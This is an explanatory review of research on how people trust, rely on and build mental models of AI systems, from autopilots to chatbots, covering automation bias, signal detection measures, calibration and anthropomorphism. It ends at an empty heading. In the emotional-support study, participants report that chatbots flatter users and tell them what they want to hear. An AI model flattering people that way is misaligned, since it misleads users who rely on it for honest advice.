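# How people interpret and respond to the behaviour of AI systems

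## What does this research study, and what are its basic ideas?

Two research traditions cover how people interpret and respond to the behaviour of AI systems. Human-factors research is about how people work with machines, and it developed around cockpits, ships and control rooms, where an operator is responsible for supervising equipment. Human-computer interaction research is about how people use computers, typically to do a task of their own on a screen. Researchers in both traditions study how people interpret what a system does, how much they trust it, and what they do next. Nearly every system they study is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the people working with it have to decide case by case whether to rely on it.

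### From autopilots to agents

The field's first problem was that people trusted automation too much or too little, which led to accidents and failed installations. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, describes how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit. A report from the US National Academies noted that the effects of cockpit automation on crews had counterparts in medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping.

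In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gathered evidence for a similar idea, that people respond to computers socially. Later work by Nass found that dominant users tend to prefer software that phrases its advice as an order ("You should definitely do this"), while submissive users tend to prefer more tentative wording.

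The two lines of research came together in the study of decision aids, programs that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. The standard experimental format became the judge-advisor system, in which participants answer first, then see the machine's recommendation, and then give a final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used some version of this sequence. They also found that 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, which limits what can be concluded about professionals.

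Chatbots brought AI systems to a wider audience. Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and has then been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such models sometimes produce hallucinations, statements that are false but sound plausible. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people how these affected them, and found that people adjusted their trust to the situation, the stakes and their own knowledge of the topic rather than rejecting the technology altogether. An agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, running code or sending email, and using the result of each action to choose the next. Today, agents are usually built on language models.

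Researchers devised most of the field's measures for autopilots and decision aids, where each output is either right or wrong. The field's definitions apply to chatbots and agents better than its scoring methods do, because a chatbot's answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and an agent may take forty actions before anyone checks them.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this literature uses Lee and See's definition of trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A much-cited definition from organisational research instead treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See organised the rival definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions,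 and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output (accept it, check it or set it aside), is a behaviour.

How people interpret an AI system doesn't fully determine how they respond to it, because other factors also affect the response. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with a suggested diagnosis for every one. Six suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts had written all of them, but half the participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to how often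 their diagnoses were right. Their diagnoses were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, though this figure is rough because each doctor saw only two such cases.

Gaube and her colleagues offer some more modest explanations. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the radiologists may have expressed scepticism because they thought they should. The doctors also saw the advice before committing to an answer, so we can't know what each would have concluded alone. Doctors don't always rate AI advice lower, either. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a similar experiment in which all the advice was correct, physicians rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as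 human.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which a doctor's trust in such an aid should rest. Performance is what the system does, including how often its readings have been right and on which conditions. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the case at hand. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits that intention; an aid meant for adult chests may do badly on a child's. People guess at the process from the performance and at the purpose from the process, and so build a mental model, which they use to predict what the system will do. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. A doctor who knows only the aid's track record has no other reason to trust it when that record worsens.

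Calibration is the match between how reliable a system is and how reliable a person, or the system itself, says it is. An aid that is right 70% of the time deserves more trust than a coin toss and much less than a laboratory test. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity, that trust can lack even when it is well calibrated on average. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who gives nearly the same rating to an aid that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A doctor with high specificity trusts the aid on fractures, doubts it on small nodules, and doubts it more on a day when the scanner is malfunctioning.

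When people's trust in an automated system doesn't match its capability, their use of it often doesn't either. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for the two failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they blamed on designers ignoring how rarely the event to be detected occurs.

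Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 of every 100 patients who have a condition and for 10 of every 100 who do not. On a ward of 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the condition, it sounds correctly 9 times and falsely 99 times, so about one alarm in twelve is real. If 500 of the 1,000 had the condition, nine alarms in ten would be real, even though the device is the same. A nurse who learns to ignore the alarm on the first ward is responding to the fact that most of its alarms there are false.

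Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. These are hard to measure because a doctor who agrees with a correct aid may have reached the same diagnosis unaided. About half the studies covered by Raees and Papangelis therefore count only the cases where the advice could have changed the outcome. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began with a wrong answer switched to the aid's right one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. Dermatologists in the web experiment *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) scored about 10% on the first (139 of 1,384 cases) and 86% on the second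 (487 of 569). The second score was high largely because they seldom followed the aid's advice, right or wrong.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning one way

A person may reject bad advice because they can recognise it or because they reject most advice. The dermatologists' two percentage scores alone do not settle which is true of them. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the mid-twentieth century for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. It separates the ability to recognise bad advice from a general tendency to reject advice.

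The theory starts from a yes-or-no judgement about whether a signal is present. Here the signal is an error by the aid, and "yes" means that the doctor rejects the recommendation. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a hit. Accepting a wrong one is a miss, which is overreliance. Rejecting a right one is a false alarm, which is underreliance. Accepting a right one is called a correct rejection, because the doctor has correctly judged that there is no error.

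Each recommendation leaves the doctor with some impression of how fishy it is. Wrong recommendations seem fishier on average, but the impressions vary, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The doctor rejects whatever passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them:

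d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.02) is about −2. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell wrong advice from right. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "yes", which here means they lean towards accepting whatever the aid recommends.

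Take three doctors who each see 100 wrong recommendations and 100 right ones.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 |
| Doctor B | 50 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 1 |
| Doctor C | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

B and C accept the same number of wrong recommendations, so a count of overreliance can't distinguish them. But B can tell good advice from bad as well as A can, and overrules the aid only when very suspicious, while C does no better than chance. B might improve if given only a reason to overrule the aid sooner. C needs better information or better training, because urging C to be more sceptical would only lead C to reject more good advice along with the bad.

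The same calculation can be applied to real data. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, judge 21 fictional cases each. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the 21, and participants learned after every case whether it had been. They rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and 112 of 680 right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.98 and a c of about 0.49. The clinicians could tell wrong recommendations from right ones to some degree, about half as well as doctors A and B. They leaned towards acceptance even though the AI was wrong in more than half the cases and they had the feedback to notice. These figures pool all 68 participants, who surely differed from one another. They also count as rejections 50 cases in which the participant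 ran out of time; without those, d′ rises to about 1.08 and c to 0.58.

### Asking people and watching them

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Self-report measures are questionnaires, with items such as "How much do you trust the AI system?". Behavioural measures record how often people accept advice, change their answer after seeing it, switch the automation on, or glance over to check on it. Some experimenters put money at stake. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to an AI system. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI system's program determined how many it returned. The number of points sent was the measure of trust. This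 differs from belief in the system's accuracy, since the experimenters told participants that the AI aimed to maximise its own points.

On average, people's stated trust in automation only weakly predicts how much they use it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected the published correlations between the two. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later journal review, added that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a small US Army experiment in which neither of two standard questionnaires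 predicted how 17 military aviators used automation in a simulator, though with so few people the experiment could have detected only a strong link.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) appears to contradict this directly. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust out of 10 after each of 30 problems, and compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem. When people first disagreed with the AI, their trust and switching to the AI's answer correlated at between 0.80 and 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

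Much of the gap comes from what each correlation compares. Patton's figures measure whether people who report more trust also use automation more, but two people with the same level of trust may give different scores. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust score and correlated the group averages, which hides variation between individuals and produces high correlations. They also asked about trust in the specific system just before each decision, while many older studies asked once at the end. So a rating taken just before a decision does help predict it, and the difference between the doctors' 26% and 8% matters. But a single questionnaire score is still a poor predictor of what a given person will do.

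Other factors can also make reliance differ from trust. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Someone overloaded may rely on a system they distrust because they cannot manage otherwise; the Army aviators followed the automation's prompts more often when their workload was high. A person who trusts an aid but trusts their own judgement more has little reason to use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI systems as sources of knowledge but relied on the AI more because of social barriers to consulting the experts.

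Questionnaires have weaknesses too, because people misremember and give answers that make them look good. They also answer about the system in general, while each decision they make concerns one case. Even when people rate a single case, their ratings may not match what they do. In Choudhury's study, clinicians rated wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower than right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

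Behaviour is no clearer a guide to attitude. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can accept the same recommendation, one out of confidence in the system and the other despite doubts, and their recorded choices will look identical. Researchers can observe whether a person followed the recommendation, but they have to ask to find out why. Many experimenters therefore now collect both behaviour and self-reports, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded ratings alongside behaviour.

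## How do people work out what an AI system is like from what it does?

How much people trust an AI system, and when they rely on it, depends partly on their mental model of it. Most users cannot look inside the system, so they build this mental model from its answers, what other people tell them and comparisons with things they already know. Their mental model is incomplete, changes with use and may be wrong.

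In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish between functional and structural mental models, following earlier research on music recommenders. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model adds how the system works. Someone with a functional model of a chatbot knows that a more detailed question tends to bring a more fitting reply. Someone with a structural model also knows that the chatbot composes its reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text, and can therefore work out why it sometimes cites a book that doesn't exist. With older kinds of automation, structural knowledge has often made people better at supervising the system. For instance, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely than drivers who know only how to operate it.

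Users without technical training rely on folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works that circulate among its users. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) reports several from people who regularly turned to chatbots for emotional support. One participant thought of the chatbot as a vastly bigger Google, and another thought it assembled its answers from databases. Such theories can lead to wrong predictions. A user who holds the database theory would expect every statement to have a source and so has no reason to expect hallucinations, but a language model without a search tool looks nothing up. Users also come up with folk theories to explain why a familiar chatbot has begun to answer differently.

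### From a few answers to a general expectation

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, broke this process into steps. A person starts with a belief about how likely the model is to answer a given question correctly. They see it answer a different question and judge whether the two are related. If they think so, they raise or lower their belief, and otherwise they keep it. They then use the model for questions where their belief passes a threshold, which is higher when mistakes are more serious.

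To measure the middle steps, the researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 test sets, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer changed nobody's belief about the other, so the researchers trained a program to look for pairs where it would. A small language model could predict people's updates fairly well. By that model's estimates, people were more likely to revise their belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People's confidence in a chatbot's chemistry ability rose little when it answered a simple question about colour correctly, but fell when it got the colour question wrong.

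Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for this lopsidedness. People assume that an abler agent does better at everything, and that what is hard for one agent is hard for all. Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one 60% and 10%. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence, then produces these expectations after a single answer:

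| What the user sees | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Expected success on easy questions | Expected success on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 78% | 35% |
| A hard question answered correctly | 86% | 90% | 53% |
| An easy question answered correctly | 61% | 81% | 41% |
| A hard question answered wrongly | 31% | 71% | 25% |
| An easy question answered wrongly | 11% | 64% | 16% |

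People lose the most confidence in an AI system when it gets something easy wrong, and one impressive answer raises their expectations of it in general. This would be sensible reasoning about a school pupil. Dreyfuss and Raux tested it on ChatGPT, where it fails, using 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. GPT-3.5, the version they used, got 82% of the problems right, against 67% for the average person, but its mistakes bore no relation to how hard people found the problems. Participants who earned money for accurate predictions still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Difficulty affected their forecasts for ChatGPT about half as much as their forecasts for a randomly chosen person, when it should have had almost no effect. They made some allowance for ChatGPT being different from a person, but not enough.

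### Systems that solve hard problems and miss easy ones

Researchers call the unevenness of AI performance the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 field experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing or format can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one, and how people cannot see the weak spots beforehand. Users therefore can't tell from a high average score whether to rely on the system for a particular question.

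People's generalisations from a few answers can make a more capable AI system worse to use, as an example from Vafa and colleagues shows. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After a short trial, a user rightly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, asks it 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics in general, asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

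It is less clear whether this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with the beliefs that people would form after seeing one answer. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best for a user who needed only 50% confidence before relying on a model, and it still led at 90%. At 99% it came last, which the researchers attributed to false confidence in larger models. But on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 at that threshold, while the top-ranked model, a much smaller one, scored 0.392. The study also used a program to estimate people's beliefs, and nobody in it chose which questions to delegate. The calculus example is logically sound, but the study is weak evidence that greater capability does harm, and the models are now several generations old.

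Dreyfuss and Raux have firmer evidence about people's choices. In one experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI system, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easier problems to humans and the harder ones to the AI. In the final round of 20 problems, this would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI throughout. Among people who worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, 34% gave it every problem and 55% split the work correctly. For the other participants, the experimenters described the system as a "black box" and removed the human touches. In that group, 15% gave it every problem and 73% split the work correctly. Relying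 too much on the AI lowered the expected score only slightly here, but some people still did so after 60 rounds of feedback.

The same habit can put people off a good system. Dewey, a chatbot for parents, usually gives useful advice but sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its failures, taken from pairs that other parents had rated equally useless. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where in the car to fit the seat would be no help, but a person might have misheard the question that way. A reply about baby food would be just as useless and much odder. Parents who saw the odder failures lost far more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it at the end, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural ones. Few parents went on to use it, roughly six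 from the first group and fifteen from the second, so the effect on lasting use is uncertain.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It differed little by the difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong, averaging 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 after hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so easy mistakes may still have lowered bids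 slightly more than hard ones. Easy mistakes did lower people's general expectations of AI more.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about predictability than about human-likeness. People accept that a calculator multiplies better than any person but can't hold a conversation, because its limits are obvious. They can learn that a system fails on simple diagrams as easily as they can learn that it fails on complex ones. This would reconcile the results, since Dewey's misunderstandings and GPT-3.5's maths errors followed no pattern a user could easily spot. Most everyday failures of language models are probably more like those errors than like the diagram failures. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the related argument that the kind of failure matters as well as the number, because people cannot anticipate or correct mistakes that come from processes so unlike their own.

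### Treating a system as someone

People project more than human difficulty onto AI systems. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, draws on psychological research to explain why. People know more about being human than about anything else, so they use human experience to make sense of opaque things that behave in complicated ways. AI experts are prone to this too. Projection also affects predictions of what a system will choose. In the experiments of *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o's.

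Reeves and Nass began studying social responses to computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In one well-known experiment from Nass's group, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave it elsewhere, as someone might when a colleague asks for feedback in person. The general finding is known as "computers are social actors". It concerns manners, and people can be polite to a machine without believing anything about its inner life.

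In a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, about two-thirds of a representative sample of Americans allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such attributions were more common among frequent users. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated the question with 410 Americans about a year later, and the share was 57%. These figures can give an exaggerated impression of people's belief in ChatGPT's consciousness, because they count every answer above 1 on a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. The median answer was 6. The same people gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for feelings such as happiness and guilt.

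Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They cited behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question more than expressions of sympathy. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises an earlier survey in which emotional expression and signs of self-reflection raised attributions of consciousness more than displays of knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives the phrase "I might be wrong" as an example of such a cue. The same cue could make one person see a mind and another doubt it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing language models as companions changes the capacities people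 credit them with.

People can talk about an AI system's beliefs and intentions without believing that it is conscious. Shevlin distinguishes ironic attributions, like those a reader makes to characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which the speaker would stand by if asked. Research reviewed in *The Embodied Hijack* found that people ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none.

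### Does it mislead, or does it help?

One view is that it is a mistake to describe AI systems in terms of minds. A language model predicts the next piece of text, so on this view it is false to say that it believes things, and saying so encourages people to trust or sympathise with something that cannot do the same for them. Shevlin calls this the "mindless machines" view and thinks the inference is often too quick. Describing a mechanism does not make every other description redundant. Someone playing against a chess program does better to think "it wants my queen" than to trace its code, whether or not they believe machines can want things. A second view is that the language of minds is a useful fiction. Shevlin doubts that users can keep treating it as fiction when companies design chatbots to seem like people, and prefers a third view, that language models may have something like beliefs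 and desires to a limited degree.

Researchers can test whether the shorthand of attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. The 2026 study *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* estimated a single belief from a model's answers to questions about probabilities, then used it to predict the model's decisions when it was asked to act. The predictions were much better for capable models than for weaker ones, which supports the shorthand and suggests that it has become more accurate as models have improved. Users may find it harder to make such predictions, because they have only a few answers and their intuition to go on, while the researchers used many answers and a statistical model.

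Problems seem to start when people attribute a belief or an ability to an AI system and then assume it has the other human traits that usually go with it. Saying "the chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" is a harmless way to predict that it will put Tuesday in the invitation. "It solved the hard problem, so it understands the easy one" uses the same kind of language, but the inference fails for the reasons Dreyfuss and Raux found.

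Colombatto and colleagues studied which beliefs about ChatGPT go with relying on its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they thought was ChatGPT's choice. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who rated it as more conscious took its advice no more often, and if anything slightly less, although they said they trusted it more in general. Accuracy stayed at about 63%, because the advice came from earlier participants and was no better than people's own answers. On factual questions, at least, overestimating a chatbot's competence seems more likely to lead to overreliance than believing it is conscious.

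When people use chatbots for emotional support, by contrast, the feeling of talking to someone is much of the appeal. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine followed 24 adults who did this at least weekly, collecting two weeks of diary entries, 75 chat transcripts and an interview with each person. In the interviews, 22 of the 24 described what the researchers call an "artificial human" mental model. They described a convincing illusion of talking to a person, sometimes one with a recognisable personality, but also a system that processes information, seems objective, and has neither a body nor feelings. They used this model to judge what the chatbot could do and what to discuss with it.

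Participants saw chatbots as partly machine-like and partly human-like. Seventeen felt safer confiding in a chatbot than in people, partly because they believed that it couldn't form an opinion of them, while its human-like side made it feel like company. These views sometimes conflicted. Some participants took the lack of humanity as a sign of objectivity, while half of the 24 worried that chatbots flatter users or foster dependence. One participant, April, valued the chatbot's lack of opinions but also complained that it told people what they wanted to hear. Volpato and colleagues suspect that warm, personalised language makes it harder for people to remember that a chatbot is a machine. Their participants were mostly young, lived in the UK and had chosen to use chatbots in this way, so the study can show what such a mental model looks like but not how common it is.

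### Does knowing how it works make people check more?

If wrong mental models cause misplaced reliance, teaching people better ones should help. Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the software turned a writer's text and instructions into suggestions. They all then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Pressing a key brought up as many as five ways to continue the sentence, and the experimenters had set the software to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

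In a quiz, 79% of people who had seen the longer video knew that the software filtered its suggestions before showing them, against 21% of the others. The researchers expected the better-informed group to steer the assistant more, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters. But both groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and the better-informed group's letters contained more errors. Of the suggestions this group accepted, 23% were faulty, against 15% in the other group, or about three accepted mistakes rather than two in a 300-word letter. The better-informed group also rated the assistant as easier to use, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Two researchers who graded the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no difference between the groups.

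So better understanding did not lead to better checking, but it is much less certain that it made checking worse. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions could be chance (p = 0.08), and the analysis of accepted errors was exploratory. The group with the short video had sixteen native English speakers and the other group had ten. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in accepted errors per word also fell just short of significance. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with 22% faulty suggestions among those who had seen the short video and 11% among the better informed. Both groups were checking to some extent, since about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have been faulty if they had picked at random.

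Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the system seem competent and so encouraged too much trust, as an explanation of a single recommendation can. The content of the lesson probably matters too. A driver who learns how cruise control works learns when it will fail. The longer video explained where suggestions came from, which would not help a writer tell which of the five contained a mistake.

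## When do people rely on AI too much, and when too little?

Most people who work with an imperfect AI system both overrely and underrely on it. The usual measure of success, the share of final decisions that are right, doesn't show which error they make more often.

### Two rates that accuracy hides

Suppose three loan officers at a bank each judge the same 100 applicants. For each applicant, the officer predicts whether the person will repay, sees an AI system's prediction, and then gives a final answer. Each officer's first answers are right for 70 applicants, and the AI's predictions are right for 80. The officer and the AI are both right for 56 applicants and both wrong for 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right 24 times and the officer 14 times.

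*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of them is right. Here the AI was right in 24 of these cases and the officer in 14. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 24 in which the officer switches to the AI's answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of the 14 in which the officer doesn't switch.

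Here is how the three officers might do:

| | Switches to right advice | Keeps a right answer against wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant officer | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 81 |
| Stubborn officer | 12 of 24 (50%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 81 |
| Middling officer | 17 of 24 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 81 |

All three officers went from 70 right answers to 81, which beat the AI, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would be equally pleased with them. But an officer who always knew when to switch would have reached 94. The compliant officer gave up ten right answers, the stubborn one ignored twelve useful corrections, and the one in between made some errors of each kind. Warning them that the AI makes mistakes might help the compliant officer but would probably make the stubborn one worse.

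*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a coarser measure, the share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. The share is 82% for the compliant officer and 34% for the stubborn one, which distinguishes the two but doesn't show whether they switched at the right times. The rates at which people take right advice and keep their own right answers can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take right advice more often than explanations that listed the features behind a prediction. The explanations with examples also led people to abandon right answers more often than no explanation did.

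Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Under an older definition, which Schemmer and colleagues trace to research on automation, only results matter, so if a machine is right 99% of the time and its operator 50%, the operator should always follow the machine. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when the machine's errors are random, because nobody could pick them out. When the errors follow a pattern, a person may be able to spot them and should judge case by case. By deliberating, the loan officers got one more answer right than the 80 they would have got by copying the AI every time. Copying would have given them a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero.

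Experiments are less realistic when participants record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Few people do this when they use a chatbot, and someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Instead of recording a first answer, the best-known recent experiments with chatbots measure people's confidence in the chatbot's answers, or compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't.

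### What models know and what people think they know

People can reject a wrong answer on its merits only if something about it seems wrong to them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the people who read its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers can see how probable the model's answer was, but users normally see only the wording. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

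Steyvers and colleagues compared people with the models in two respects. The calibration gap concerns the overall level of confidence. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands, compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences. The discrimination gap concerns whether right answers get higher estimates than wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a random right answer received a higher estimate than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

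A user can be well calibrated but bad at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right. A user who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right has no calibration error, but can't tell which answers to doubt. A user who gives every right answer 95% and every wrong one 85% has a calibration error of 41 percentage points but discriminates perfectly, and only needs to learn that 85% is a sign that an answer is wrong.

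The people in the experiment did poorly on both discrimination and calibration. They scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on discrimination, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 29 points, mostly because they overestimated the model, and it was the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

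The choice of questions accounts for some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and as a result the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The low discrimination scores are harder to explain by the choice of questions, because that measure compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

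In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at different lengths. People gave lower estimates when the explanations sounded less sure. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

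But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so knowing that its answer was doubtful was not enough for them to find a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

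These models are now old, and the gaps may have changed in size. However a model words its answers, it can still convey uncertainty only as well as it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published scores for this ability, called discrimination, on factual questions, and most fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

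### A chatbot that is nearly always wrong

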